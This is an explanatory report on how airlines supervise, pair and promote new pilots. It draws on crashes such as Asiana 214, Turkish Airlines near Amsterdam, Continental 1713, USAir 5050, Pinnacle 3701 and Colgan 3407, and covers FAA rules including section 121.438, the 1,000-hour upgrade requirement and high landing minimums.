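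The Asiana instructor did much the same, first remarking that the aircraft was high and later pushing the thrust levers. Gradual hints work well when there is time for several, but late in an approach there may be time for only one. Dekker adds that general guidance on when to take over has proved almost impossible to write, and that instructors at Turkish Airlines had not discussed the question in general terms at their monthly meetings.

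### Could better training have prevented the Amsterdam crash?

Sidney Dekker wrote his report at the request of the Dutch Safety Board, which wanted a separate study of why the crew acted as they did. He and the board agreed on much. The board accepted that the pilots could not have known how the altimeter affected the autothrottle, and thought Boeing should have warned airlines. It also recommended making the altimeters more reliable and correcting the autothrottle's response to false readings.

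The board held that the captain should have gone around at 1,000 feet, that the pilots failed to monitor their speed, and that their communication did not follow the airline's procedures. Dekker, however, found no persuasive evidence of poor teamwork in the cockpit recording. The crew had lowered the landing gear and set the flaps early to prepare for the short approach, and each step seemed to confirm that they could complete the approach.

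Dekker argued that crews usually decide to continue an approach by repeatedly asking themselves whether the landing still looks possible, rather than by checking a list of criteria. In his account, early signs that it is possible tend to outweigh later, weaker signs that it is not. Industry figures in the NTSB's report on Asiana 214, quoted by Lacagnina, show that crews continue about 97 percent of unstable approaches to a landing. Teaching alone therefore cannot explain the failure to go around in these two accidents.

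Dekker writes that some chief pilots have tried rewarding any crew that goes around, with no questions asked. The reward may be only a bottle of wine, and the managers report modest success. A trainee who expects to be marked down for a bad approach has an incentive not to go around.

Dekker argues more broadly that no airline should have relied on training and experience to protect a crew from this design. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737, and the airline's training at least matched the industry standard. To catch the problem, the pilots had to notice that the thrust levers did not move forward again and that the aircraft did not stop slowing down. People are bad at noticing when something fails to happen, especially when a machine has so far done what they expected. After the crash, Boeing advised crews to monitor their instruments carefully. Dekker objected that this left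 in place a system in which one faulty sensor could lead to disaster.

Some evidence counts against the strongest version of this claim. The same false landing mode had come on in this aircraft on each of the two previous days, and the Dutch Safety Board later learned of four similar incidents. In those four, the crews switched off the autothrottle and landed safely, Lacagnina reports, so ordinary training and attention can evidently be enough. But those crews may have had an easier task, for example if they joined the glide path from below, where idle engines would have looked wrong immediately.

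In 2004, Boeing's safety review board discussed two incidents in which the landing mode came on far too high, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to intervene. That was probably true of most crews on most days, but it was not safe to assume of every crew, including one in which the captain was teaching.

Newer software could reduce the problem by comparing the two altimeters and blocking the landing mode if they disagreed, but it worked only with one manufacturer's equipment. According to SKYbrary, only about a quarter of the airline's 52 aircraft of this model had been delivered with that equipment. The Dutch Safety Board found that even this software did not entirely eliminate the problem.

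The Asiana 214 crash partly supports Dekker's argument. Other Asiana pilots and instructors shared the trainee's misunderstanding of the autothrottle, so a better instructor might have believed the same thing. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60 percent of pilots said they did not feel comfortable with their aircraft's automation until they had flown it on the line for about three months. Supervised flying in the United States can last less than two weeks, so pilots do much of their learning after the instructor has left.

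This also limits what a third pilot can add. An extra observer helps most when they are likely to notice things the other two don't. In both cockpits, the pilots had learned the automation from the same manuals and courses, and on the Turkish flight they were working through the same checklist.

### How often does supervision fail?

These accidents show that an instructor may fail to step in, even with thousands of hours on the aircraft and another pilot watching. We can't work out how often that happens from the accidents alone, because we would also need to know how many supervised flights airlines operate, how often trainees make dangerous mistakes on them, and how many of those mistakes instructors correct.

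The last number is especially hard to find. Investigators publish long reports on crashes, but when an instructor takes over at 300 feet and lands safely, the only record may be a note in the trainee's file. Pilots do not reliably report even technical faults. The Dutch Safety Board found 148 false altimeter readings in the data from the Turkish aircraft's previous 1,143 flights. The airline's crews filed 550 safety reports in 2008 but did not mention problems with the altimeters in any of them.

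A simple accident rate could also mislead. Supervised flights have a newcomer at the controls, so they might have more accidents than ordinary flights even if instructors prevented most of the accidents newcomers would otherwise have had. A fair test would compare them with flights by the same newcomers without an instructor, but no responsible airline would allow those flights.

Airlines could run a more practical test by using recorded flight data to compare how often crews go around after an unstable approach on supervised and ordinary flights. If instructors let more of these approaches continue, that would suggest that teaching delays the decision to go around. If the rates were the same, the problem would lie with airline crews in general, and better training for instructors would solve only a small part of it.

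## Which landings may a new first officer make, and with which captains?

When supervision ends, a new first officer starts flying with ordinary captains, some of whom are also new to the job. Two American crews that paired a new first officer with a new captain crashed on takeoff, at Denver in 1987 and at New York's LaGuardia in 1989. The FAA responded with section 121.438 of Part 121, which reserves some takeoffs and landings for the captain and stops airlines from pairing two pilots who are both new to the aircraft type.

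The figures below come from two NTSB accident reports, *Crash after takeoff due to icing, Continental Airlines, Inc., Flight 1713* (1987) and *USAir, Inc., Boeing 737-400, LaGuardia Airport, Flushing, New York, September 20, 1989*.

| Pilot | Total flying hours | Hours on the type | Hours on the type in that seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental 1713, captain | 12,125, about half as flight engineer | 166 | 33 |
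| Continental 1713, first officer | 3,186 | 36 | 36 |
| USAir 5050, captain | 5,525 | about 2,625 | about 140 |
| USAir 5050, first officer | 3,287 | 8 | 8 |

### Continental 1713

On November 15, 1987, a Continental Airlines DC-9 took off from Denver for Boise, Idaho, in moderate snow. It rolled over just after leaving the ground and came to rest upside down. Both pilots, a flight attendant and 25 passengers died, and 54 people survived.

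The captain was starting his third trip in command of a DC-9, and the first officer was starting his second since finishing supervised flying. The first officer had not flown for 24 days because he was on reserve. Continental's chief pilot at Denver noticed this and "bought" the trip from a more senior pilot so that the first officer could stay in practice. That was sensible, but it put him in a snowstorm with a captain who had 33 hours in command of the type.

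Before departure, a flight attendant asked the captain which pilot would land when they returned to Denver. She was worried about the weather and knew the first officer was new. The captain said he would make that landing himself. Since pilots usually take turns, this probably explains why the first officer flew the outbound leg, including the takeoff in snow. The NTSB thought the captain should have made the takeoff, let the first officer fly the rest of that leg, and flown the return himself.

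The aircraft waited about 27 minutes for takeoff after de-icing, and a thin layer of ice formed on the wings. Continental's manual called for another inspection after 20 minutes in such weather, but neither pilot did one. The first officer then raised the nose about twice as fast as recommended, the wing stalled, and the captain did not stop him in time.

The board concluded that the probable cause was the captain's failure to de-ice the plane a second time. It listed the lack of regulatory or company controls on newly qualified crews as a contributing factor. It argued that a captain with more DC-9 experience might have noticed the nose rising too quickly, blocked the control column and let the speed build up.

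The first officer also had a record of poor performance. A previous employer had dismissed him after he failed a check flight three times, but Continental's background check described his work as "very good". During his DC-9 training he lost control of the simulator with an engine out and had to repeat the session. Pairing limits would not have screened out a weak pilot, and it is hard to tell how much lack of practice contributed to his poor takeoff.

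The NTSB objected to pairing the two pilots. Days after the crash, a Continental spokesman had told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that "most pilots, over their careers, move very safely from one aircraft to another," which was a fair defence of each pilot separately but did not address the pairing.

### USAir 5050

On the night of September 20, 1989, a USAir Boeing 737-400 began its takeoff from a wet runway at LaGuardia with the first officer at the controls. He had finished his supervised flying 39 days earlier and had not flown again until that evening, when the captain flew the short leg from Baltimore. This was his first 737 takeoff without a check pilot. During his operating experience, he had watched 12 landings from the observer's seat and made only two himself. He then made three more on a line check.

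While the aircraft was parked, a person or an object had accidentally turned the rudder trim knob on the console between the pilots. This set the trim fully to the left, which held the rudder about 16 degrees off centre. The captain didn't notice, although the rudder pedals were more than four inches out of line and the aircraft pulled left as he taxied. He had about 2,600 hours on the 737, but only about 140 of them were in the captain's seat, and a pilot can't taxi the aircraft from the other seat.

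The first officer pressed the wrong autothrottle button at the start of the takeoff, and the captain set the power for him. The aircraft began to drift left. At 106 knots the cockpit recorder picked up the captain saying "got the steering". He later testified that he had said "You've got the steering." The first officer thought he had heard "I've got the steering" and eased his foot off the right pedal. For a few seconds, each pilot seemed to expect the other to steer.

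The captain abandoned the takeoff at 130 knots, five knots above the speed by which the crew had to decide whether to stop. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into Bowery Bay, and two of the 57 passengers died.

The NTSB found that the crew could have taken off safely despite the rudder setting, or stopped on the runway. It attributed the accident to the captain, who did not notice the setting and neither rejected the takeoff in time nor took enough control to continue it. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-401 N416US, Wednesday 20 September 1989*, board member Jim Burnett would have added USAir's failure to provide an "adequately experienced and seasoned flight crew" as a contributing factor.

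### From advice to regulation

After the Denver crash, the NTSB (1988) asked the FAA to set minimum experience levels for captains and first officers, and to bar airlines from pairing two pilots who both fell below those levels. The industry was growing fast while experienced pilots were becoming scarcer, and the board thought pilots were moving into more responsible jobs with less "seasoning" than before.

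In January 1988 the FAA had issued a bulletin recommending that airlines avoid such pairings. A survey that summer showed that 41 percent of Part 121 airlines had a policy on the matter, and the agency decided it could rely on voluntary compliance. The NTSB classified this response as unacceptable.

The FAA changed its mind after the LaGuardia crash and asked a government-industry task force to study the question. A committee made recommendations in September 1990, the FAA proposed a rule in 1993, and the final version took effect in August 1995, almost seven years after the NTSB's request.

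Even then, the Air Transport Association argued that the bulletin was enough. The FAA replied that the bulletin was not mandatory, and that most airlines already followed it, so a rule would cost them little. By the same reasoning, a rule would change practice mainly at the airlines that had ignored the bulletin.

### When the captain must take off and land

Section 121.438 applies until a first officer has flown 100 hours in that position on the type in Part 121 operations. Until then, the captain must make every takeoff and landing in the situations below, unless the captain is a qualified check pilot. The FAA lists them as follows:

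- at a special airport, whether the FAA or the airline has designated it;
- when the latest weather report gives a prevailing visibility of three-quarters of a mile or less;
- when the runway visual range is 4,000 feet or less;
- when the runway has water, snow, slush or something similar on it that may affect the aircraft's performance;
- when reports describe braking on the runway as less than "good";
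- when the wind across the runway exceeds 15 knots;
- when there are reports of windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, near the airport;
- whenever the captain considers it prudent.

A special airport is one where surrounding terrain, obstacles, or complicated arrival and departure procedures make flying unusually demanding. Juneau, in the mountains of southeastern Alaska, is an example. Part 121 normally allows a captain to fly to one only if either of the two pilots has flown there in the past 12 months or the captain has studied the airport from approved pictures.

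The visibility limits are stricter than the usual landing minimums of half a mile, or 2,400 feet of runway visual range. When visibility is between those minimums and the limits in the list, the flight can still land, but the captain must make the landing.

The restrictions do not last long for most first officers. Supervised hours count toward the 100, so a new jet pilot who has done 25 needs 75 more. That takes about five weeks at 60 to 70 hours a month, which the FAA gave as the average. Meanwhile, the first officer can fly the rest of the route, make takeoffs and landings in good conditions, and practise them in bad conditions with a check pilot.

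Under these limits, the captain would have had to make the takeoff at Denver, where the runway visual range was 2,000 feet, and probably also at LaGuardia, where the runway was wet. This might not have prevented either crash. At Denver, there would still have been ice on the wings, though the captain might have raised the nose more gently. At LaGuardia, the rudder would still have been badly set, but the pilots would have had less reason to be confused about who was steering.

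### Should captains decide for themselves?

Several airlines wanted to leave the choice to the captain. Alaska Airlines pointed out that a first officer sometimes has more hours on the aircraft than the captain, so the rule could give a difficult landing to the less experienced pilot. United said that operations at some special airports were "entirely unremarkable". The Regional Airline Association thought the last item on the list, the captain's own judgement, would be enough for special airports.

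ALPA supported the restrictions in principle but wanted some flexibility. It argued that a captain who had to make every landing on a day of short flights in bad weather might become very tired, and that letting the first officer land could then be safer. The FAA answered that a captain too tired to land should not be on duty. It also said that making these landings was consistent with the captain's responsibility for the flight, even if the first officer knew the aircraft better.

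The accidents are a better argument against relying on the captain's discretion. The LaGuardia captain had no federal or company rule on which pilot should fly, and the Denver captain let the first officer take off in a snowstorm. A new captain may not yet be good at judging what a new first officer can handle.

Alaska Airlines also made the more practical objection that the limits would keep new first officers from landing at 30 percent of its airports and at every airport in Russia. It said the condition about water, snow and slush would leave captains making all the landings from September to April or May. New pilots would therefore miss the experience of those landings just after training, when their "procedural awareness is at its highest level." The airline suggested relying on braking reports alone to judge the runway, as the task force had originally recommended.

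The FAA replied that first officers could gain this experience after their first 100 hours, and that gaining it earlier could compromise safety. This did not fully address the problem, because the limit counts hours rather than landings. A first officer who finishes supervision in October might reach 100 hours with very few landings, and then be allowed to land on a snowy runway in January. An airline could avoid this by scheduling more flights with check pilots, if it had enough of them.

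Alaska's alternative also had a weakness, because a limit based only on braking reports might have let the first officer make the LaGuardia takeoff. The runway was wet but drained very well, and tests after the accident found that it still gave reasonable grip.

### The 75-hour pairing rule

Section 121.438 also requires at least one of the two pilots to have 75 hours of Part 121 flying on the aircraft type being flown. Hours in either seat count, so a captain who has just upgraded can use hours flown as a first officer.

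The FAA had asked whether the figure should be 100 hours. The NTSB said yes, because it doubted that 75 hours were enough for a pilot to handle a problem safely on a new type. It wanted the hours to be flown in the pilot's current position. ALPA agreed, and wanted the count to start only after supervision ended. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations also asked for at least 100 hours after supervision.

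Alaska Airlines said 75 hours seemed arbitrary, asked whether a longer period would make flying any safer, and warned that it would require more reserve pilots. United, the Air Transport Association and the Regional Airline Association admitted that the number might be arbitrary, but supported it because they thought it would meet the FAA's aim without too much disruption.

Which hours counted mattered more than whether 75 or 100 were required. According to the NTSB, the FAA had informally suggested a limit of 150 hours in the pilot's current position in 1989 or 1990. The table applies each version to the two crews that crashed, assuming that at least one pilot had to have the required hours and that newly upgraded captains were covered.

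| Version | Continental 1713 | USAir 5050 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 hours on the type in either seat (adopted) | Allowed | Allowed |
| 100 hours on the type in the current seat (NTSB and ALPA) | Barred | Allowed |
| 150 hours on the type in the current seat (early FAA suggestion) | Barred | Barred |

The pairing rule the FAA adopted would therefore have allowed both of the crews whose accidents led to it. The Denver captain had 166 hours on the DC-9 and the LaGuardia captain had thousands on the 737, but both lacked time as captains.

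The FAA defended its choice by saying that total experience on the aircraft mattered most in pairing pilots. It also argued that safety would come from the 1995 changes combined, rather than from any one limit. The second argument is stronger, because the changes would have required the USAir first officer to complete 25 hours of supervised flying in which he did the job himself. The requirement for 100 hours in 120 days would also have discouraged the airline from leaving him idle for 39 days.

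Hours on the type should arguably count too. The trainee on Asiana 214 had already commanded two other types, but he had not learned from flying them how the 777's autothrottle worked. A pairing rule could require both kinds of experience, though airlines would then have fewer crews to choose from.

The airlines disagreed about whether to exempt pilots who were only changing aircraft. The committee had wanted to exempt them, which would have let a new captain with 25 hours on a type fly with a first officer who had 15. Alaska Airlines supported an exemption because these pilots already knew the company's routes and procedures. The Regional Airline Association added that the accidents had involved only pilots who were new to their positions. United did not object to including everyone, which is what the FAA decided to do.

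### What did the limits cost?

The FAA expected the 1995 changes to cost $45.2 million over ten years, almost none of it from Section 121.438. It assumed that having captains make the difficult takeoffs and landings would cost nothing. For the pairing requirement, it assumed that each of 76 airlines would need one week of a programmer's time to change its scheduling software, at $1,300 per airline, or $98,800 in total.

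Northwest Airlines estimated its costs at $3.7 million for pilots changing aircraft and $380,000 for pilots in initial training. Its union contract required it to pay any pilot who lost a scheduled flight to a trainee. The FAA replied that better scheduling would avoid those payments.

That was more plausible for large airlines than for small ones. The FAA estimated that pairing restrictions applied to about 13 percent of pilots at major airlines and 38 percent at regional ones. If airlines paired captains and first officers at random, and the same share of each were restricted, both pilots would be restricted in about one crew in 60 at a major airline and one in seven at a regional airline. The majors also averaged 620 pilots per aircraft type, compared with 76 at the regionals, so they could find a replacement more easily.

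The FAA valued preventing one accident at $92.5 million, mostly for the lives saved. It expected two similar accidents over the next ten years without the changes, and assumed the changes would prevent at least one. In present value, the benefit was $65 million and the cost was about $33 million.

The assumption about prevention was largely a guess. The FAA supported it by writing that the NTSB had found pilot inexperience to be the probable cause of both accidents, which overstated the board's findings. Still, on the FAA's figures, the changes would pay for themselves even if they prevented only about half an accident in ten years.

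### New airlines and new aircraft

If the pairing rule had no exceptions, a new airline couldn't start flying with pilots who were all new to its aircraft. The FAA may therefore relax the 75-hour requirement at an airline's request when a new airline has no pilots who meet it, when an existing airline introduces a new type, or when an airline opens a base whose pilots must qualify on the aircraft flown there.

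Boeing worried that the rule would stop its pilots from helping airlines introduce new models. The FAA said an airline could use the same exception to fly with Boeing's pilots. The agency did not adopt a proposal from AMR Eagle, a regional airline group, to allow exceptions for daytime flights in good weather.

These exceptions apply only to pairing. A first officer at a new airline still cannot land on a slushy runway before reaching 100 hours, unless the captain is a check pilot. Otherwise the captain must make the landing, and that captain may be almost as new to the aircraft.

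### The European rule on inexperienced crews

The European Union's air operations regulation allows no more than one inexperienced pilot in a flight crew. Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, a pilot who has completed a type rating or command course and the supervised flying that follows still counts as inexperienced until they have flown either 100 hours and 10 flights on the type within 120 days, or 150 hours and 20 flights with no time limit.

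The European standard also covers command courses, which makes it closer to what the NTSB and ALPA wanted. A first officer with years on an aircraft counts as inexperienced again after becoming its captain, and cannot fly with a brand-new first officer for a while. The standard would have barred the Denver crew in the American accidents from flying together, but probably not the LaGuardia crew, whose captain had flown about 140 hours in command over roughly three months.

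National authorities may accept fewer hours or flights in some cases, including when an airline is starting up or introducing a new type.

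## What must a first officer do to become a captain?

An experienced first officer can already fly the aircraft. According to the FAA, a first officer's type-rating test now includes the same manoeuvres as a captain's. Upgrade, the move from first officer to captain on the same aircraft type, changes the pilot's responsibilities far more than it changes the flying.

Some of the handling does change because the captain normally sits on the left, and a pilot can reach some controls only from that side. On a Boeing 737, the captain flies with the left hand on the control column and the right on the thrust levers, the reverse of what a first officer is used to. The FAA (2020) requires training in these differences because a pilot who has served only in the right-hand seat would not know them.

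Getting used to having the final say is harder. A first officer who thinks the wings need de-icing again can say so, but the captain has to decide, with a full cabin and a schedule to keep. The captain also decides whether to accept an aircraft with a faulty part or wait for a storm to pass, and what to do about a first officer who is flying badly. A first officer can spend years watching captains refuse to fly and never have to defend such a refusal to the company.

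### Seniority decides who gets the offer

US airlines usually promote first officers to captain by seniority rather than by judging who is most promising. An airline that needs captains announces vacancies by aircraft type and base, and its pilots bid for them. Under most union contracts, the job goes to the most senior qualified bidder. Seniority depends on the date the airline hired the pilot, so a pilot who moves to another airline normally starts again at the bottom of the new airline's seniority list.

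The wait therefore depends mainly on how fast the airline is growing and how many senior pilots are retiring. In 2013, the FAA estimated that upgrading typically took about 5 years at regional airlines and 10 at major ones. Some pilots wait longer by choice, because a senior first officer with a good schedule may have to go back on reserve as a junior captain.

Seniority protects pilots from favouritism and makes it harder for managers to withhold a promotion to punish a first officer for speaking up about safety. But it takes no account of judgement, so the airline relies on its course and checks to stop unsuitable candidates. The airline can use these to reject a pilot who falls below the standard, but it doesn't use them to choose the best of those who meet it.

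Seniority also tends to put inexperienced pilots together. New captains and new first officers are both near the bottom of their lists, so without a pairing rule they would probably fly together more often than by chance.

### Why 1,000 hours at an airline?

Before becoming a captain, a pilot must have 1,000 hours of airline flying or an approved equivalent. The FAA introduced this requirement in 2013 to fix a problem that another change in the same rule created.

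Previously, a pilot could join an airline with as few as 190 hours but needed 1,500 to become a captain. A pilot hired at the minimum would therefore fly more than 1,000 hours as a first officer, alongside a captain, before qualifying for command. Once first officers also needed the airline transport pilot certificate, a new pilot could arrive with the 1,500 hours previously required only of captains.

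The FAA feared that an airline might then pair two pilots with little or no airline experience. It also wanted captains to have at least a year of airline flying behind them. A pilot who flies 750 hours a year, which the FAA gave as the average, takes about 16 months to reach 1,000 hours.

More than 40 commenters thought 1,000 hours was too many. Delta suggested 750, which it said would give a pilot about 18 months of flying and experience with seasonal weather, mechanical faults, difficult passengers and air traffic control problems. Purdue University and several others wanted upgrades to depend on competence rather than hours. Boeing and JetBlue argued that flight time alone does not give anyone a chance to assess whether a pilot can act as captain.

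The flight-hours requirement adds to the training and checks. Hours do not measure judgement, but they give the pilot time to encounter problems that a short course can't include. How much the pilot learns from those problems depends on the captains they fly with and how varied the flying is.

The Regional Airline Association objected on behalf of small cargo airlines, whose flights are so short that a first officer might need three years or more to reach 1,000 hours. The FAA refused to make an exception, because it doesn't set different pilot qualifications for cargo and passenger flights. It also rejected the training company CAE's suggestion to consider a minimum number of hours on the aircraft type. The agency said that the aim was experience of airline operations and that the type rating already covered aircraft handling.

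A pilot can earn the 1,000 hours on one aircraft type and then take command of another. A pilot who does this has to take the longer initial course for captains, because under the eCFR upgrade training is only for pilots who have already served as first officers on the new type.

The FAA expected the requirement to have minimal costs and benefits, because most first officers already waited much longer than 16 months. It matters most when an airline is short of captains. In the early 2020s, for example, some regional airlines offered upgrades to first officers as soon as they reached 1,000 hours.

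### Which flying counts?

The list of qualifying experience is narrow, although the FAA (2022) widened it. The table shows the position after that change.

| Flying experience | Credit toward the 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| First officer at a US airline under Part 121 | All |
| Captain at a US airline before July 31, 2013 | All, since 2022 |
| Captain on commuter, charter and shared-ownership flights that require the captain to hold an airline transport pilot certificate | All |
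| Captain on certain other charter flights in multi-engine aircraft | All, since 2022 |
| Military pilot in command of a multi-engine turbine aeroplane that needs more than one pilot | Up to 500 hours |
| Military pilot in command of a similar aircraft that can take off vertically, such as the V-22 Osprey | Included in the same 500 hours, since 2022 |
| First officer outside Part 121 | None |
| Pilot at a foreign airline | None |

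The credit for earlier captains corrected an oversight. The 2013 rule exempted anyone serving as an airline captain on July 31 of that year. A former captain who was not serving that day could not count any of their hours in command, although a first officer's hours counted in full. The FAA had been granting individual exemptions before it changed the rule, and no commenter opposed the change.

Military pilots get only partial credit because the FAA wanted them to spend time in a civilian crew, learning civil regulations and the airline's procedures. ALPA, the pilots' union, wanted a lower limit on the credit for pilots of aircraft like the Osprey, which may do many of their takeoffs and landings vertically. The FAA kept the limit at 500 hours.

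Foreign airline pilots get no credit, however long they have been captains. The FAA accepted that their flying was similar but cited different regulations, possible cultural differences and a possible lack of experience in US airspace. Those differences don't seem to justify disregarding ten years in command of the same aircraft. A shorter period as a first officer, like the one for military pilots, would have addressed most of them.

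### Pinnacle 3701 and Colgan 3407

Two regional airline crashes led to the current course for new captains. Both captains had passed their airlines' training, and the NTSB criticised both crews' behaviour as well as their flying.

On October 14, 2004, two Pinnacle Airlines pilots were flying an empty regional jet to Minneapolis. They climbed to 41,000 feet, its maximum approved altitude, largely to see if they could. The jet lost speed and stalled, and both engines stopped. The pilots at first told air traffic control that only one engine had failed, and they did not prepare for an emergency landing in time. They could not restart either engine, and both died when the jet crashed about 2.5 miles from the airport at Jefferson City, Missouri.

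According to the FAA, the NTSB listed the pilots' unprofessional behaviour, departures from procedure and poor airmanship first among the probable causes. At the time, Pinnacle gave new captains two hours of leadership training, covering authority, responsibility and leadership styles.

On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo when its speed fell too low and the stall warning went off. The captain pulled back on the control column when he should have pushed forward, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into a house. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

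The NTSB named the captain's response to the warning as the probable cause. It listed his failure to manage the flight effectively among the contributing factors, along with the crew's failure to follow the "sterile" flight deck rule. The rule bans nonessential activities, including casual conversation, during taxi, takeoff, landing and most other flight below 10,000 feet. The captain was responsible for enforcing it but joined in the conversation himself.

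Colgan's new captains took a one-day leadership course, but it dealt mainly with administrative duties. The NTSB found little in the course about leading a crew, overseeing its work or exercising authority, and concluded that specific leadership training would help standardise and reinforce those skills.

The board did not list either leadership course among the causes, so the argument for better courses is an inference. A better course might have made the Colgan captain more likely to stop the conversation, but it would not have taught him to recover from a stall. The Pinnacle pilots presumably knew they were not meant to test the aircraft's limits for fun, and it is unclear how much additional classroom time would have restrained them.

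### Did Pinnacle's new course produce better captains?

Pinnacle expanded its leadership training from two hours to eight after the crash. The new course covered briefing and debriefing, decisions in emergencies, risk management and use of the crew's resources, and included practice runs of the simulator scenarios. Another reason to change the training was that 22 percent of the airline's upgrading pilots had failed in July 2004, three months before the crash.

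In October 2006, Pinnacle told the NTSB that 92 percent of upgrading pilots were passing on the first attempt and 95 percent overall. If the earlier 22 percent failure rate also referred to first attempts, it had fallen to 8 percent.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the new captains were better. The first figure covers a single month, and the FAA does not say how many pilots took the course. Two failures among nine candidates would produce that figure. Pinnacle may also have chosen July 2004 as its starting point because the month was unusually bad, in which case the rate would probably have improved anyway. The candidates, examiners or technical training could have changed over the following two years.

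The pass rate also has a more basic weakness as a measure of leadership, because candidates who rehearse simulator scenarios should do better on similar ones in a check, whether or not they become better at running a crew. A higher pass rate could even mean that weak candidates who would previously have failed were now passing. To find out whether leadership had improved, Pinnacle would have needed to compare captains from the old and new courses on ordinary flights, for example by how often they continued unstable approaches or skipped checklists.

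### What the upgrade course now contains

In 2010, Congress ordered the FAA to write rules on leadership training and mentoring. The agency proposed them in 2016, published the final version in 2020 and gave airlines until April 2022 to change their upgrade courses.

In the classroom, future captains study the procedures specific to their new seat and job, along with decision making, authority and conflict resolution. Under the eCFR, they must also receive instruction in leadership and command, including the sterile flight deck rule, and take part in an instructor-led discussion. The NTSB wanted these discussions to be only in person, and ALPA wanted at least half of the leadership training in a classroom. The FAA allowed video conferencing, but clicking through slides alone doesn't meet the requirement.

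The course also teaches pilots how to mentor new hires by passing on high standards of flying and professional conduct. The FAA had proposed that each airline set up a committee to run a formal mentoring programme, but it decided instead to rely on training every captain, so that new first officers would have a trained mentor beside them on every flight. Captains are expected to fill this role even on their first unsupervised trip, when they are still learning the job themselves.

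Pilots training to become captains must practise leadership and technical skills together in the simulator, in scenarios that may cover all or part of a flight. A scenario could combine a hydraulic fault with worsening weather and a first officer who wants to land immediately. The captain would have to divide the work, settle the disagreement and choose an airport, while making sure someone was still flying the aircraft.

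ALPA wanted mentoring in the simulator as well. The FAA refused because an instructor would have to force a mentoring opportunity into the scenario, which would make it less realistic.

Ameristar, a charter and cargo airline, asked how much scenario training would count as "sufficient" under the rule. The FAA declined to set a figure, so that airlines could design courses around their own aircraft, routes and risks. The FAA also set no minimum number of hours for the leadership classes. A fixed minimum might not have helped much, since Colgan's one-day course was probably about as long as Pinnacle's improved one. Much depends on the FAA inspectors who approve each airline's programme.

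The new course can be shorter than the old one in other ways. Upgrading pilots no longer have to repeat every ground subject and manoeuvre from initial training, because they already hold the type rating and review the material each year. ALPA opposed the cuts, partly because pilots may have learned some of the material many years earlier. The FAA kept some rare but dangerous situations in the simulator training, including windshear and full stalls.

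The rule also reduced recurrent classroom training. Overall, the FAA expected it to cost airlines $90.0 million over ten years and save them $95.5 million.

### Who tests a new captain's judgement?

After the course, the pilot takes a proficiency check covering every required manoeuvre. Examiners may waive some items in other checks but not in this one, because the pilot may not have practised them all during the shorter course.

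The check does not grade leadership. ALPA argued that an airline should not fail a pilot on leadership alone unless it had clear, objective and measurable standards. Instructors come from different backgrounds, and one may see decisiveness where another sees a captain who doesn't listen. The FAA replied that it had not proposed to evaluate leadership in the check, and left airlines to decide how to ensure captains were adequately trained.

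An upgrading pilot therefore has to show that they can handle an engine failure to a set standard, but not a difficult conversation with a first officer. The supervised flights that follow partly make up for this, because the check pilot sees how the new captain plans a flight, deals with delays and treats the crew, and can withhold approval. But these flights may be uneventful, and because the check pilot is still in command, the trainee never has to make an unpopular decision entirely alone.

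Existing captains had to complete the leadership and mentoring classes by April 2023. All captains must now repeat them every three years, although ALPA wanted a yearly refresher. The FAA accepted that these skills fade, but thought they would fade slowly because captains use them on every flight. Captains do use routine leadership skills that often, but they may go years without having to overrule a colleague in an emergency.

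### The European command course

The European Union's air operations regulation also requires first officers who are becoming captains to take a command course. It includes simulator training, a proficiency check in which the candidate acts as captain, and training in command responsibilities and crew cooperation. The candidate then completes the supervised flights and passes a line check as captain.

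The European sequence is much like the American one, but the experience requirements differ. European airlines set their own minimum experience for command in their operations manuals. The captain of an airliner also needs a European airline transport pilot licence, which requires 1,500 hours, including at least 500 in multi-pilot operations. First officers can start with only a commercial licence and around 200 hours, so many earn most of the 1,500 at an airline. Europe therefore still has the built-in apprenticeship that the United States had to replace with the 1,000-hour requirement.

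Europe also goes further on crew cooperation. Under its guidance, airlines should assess captains' cooperation skills during line checks. Poor cooperation alone should not normally fail a pilot, but it can if the behaviour could reduce safety margins to an unacceptable level. This partly addresses ALPA's concern about subjective grading, because the examiner has to connect the behaviour to a risk.

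The two systems have moved closer on long flights, where a first officer may have to take charge while the captain sleeps. US airlines argued that these first officers did not need leadership training because the captain was still on board. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines worldwide, said this position was inconsistent with European requirements. The FAA decided that first officers on flights needing three or more pilots must take the leadership and command training, but not the mentoring part.

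### What happens to pilots who fail?

Public data on failed upgrades are scarce. Pinnacle's figures for 2006 suggest that 8 percent of candidates failed at first and 5 percent never passed, so only about three in eight of those who failed at first passed later. One airline's figures are weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

A candidate who fails usually gets more training and another attempt. Airlines and their union contracts generally set the number of attempts and the wait between them. Pilots who still don't pass often go back to flying as first officers, and some airlines let them try again after a year or more. Repeated failures can end a pilot's career at the airline.

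A pilot who passes a check on the second attempt may still have the problem that caused the first failure. The captain of Colgan 3407 failed his first check for command, on a smaller turboprop in 2007, and passed after retraining. He had also failed several tests earlier in his career. He eventually met the standard each time, so no single result was a reason to stop him from flying.

Under the eCFR, airlines must now regularly analyse pilots' whole records as part of each training programme, to identify those with weaknesses or multiple failed checks. They must then give these pilots remedial training and track their progress. The regulation does not set a number of failures that should rule out a pilot for command.

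Failed checks can also affect the airline. Part 121 lets pilots who progress quickly skip some of the planned flight training hours if their instructors recommend them and they pass the check. If pilots fail 20 percent of those checks at a training base over six months, the airline can't use that option there until the FAA finds that the base's training has improved.

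## Why do new captains need better weather to land?

A captain who has passed the upgrade course and the supervised flights commands passenger flights with full authority, but is not yet allowed to land in the worst weather the airline otherwise accepts. For the captain's first 100 hours in command of an aircraft type, section 121.652 of Part 121 requires high minimums, which are stricter than the airline's ordinary landing minimums.

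When the FAA put the limit into its regulations with *Civil Air Regulations Amendment 41-37* (1961), it explained that an approach to the lowest minimums "requires the highest degree of pilot familiarity with the airplane", including its controls, instruments and performance. The agency believed that captains needed 100 hours in command of a new type to become that familiar with it, but the amendment offers no data for the figure.

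### What the limit adds

The current rule, in the eCFR's *Landing weather minimums*, adds 100 feet to the minimum height and half a mile to the minimum visibility. It applies at regular, provisional and refuelling airports, practically everywhere an airline plans to land. On a standard precision approach, the figures change as follows:

| | Experienced captain | New captain |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest height without seeing the runway | 200 feet | 300 feet |
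| Least visibility | Half a mile | One mile |
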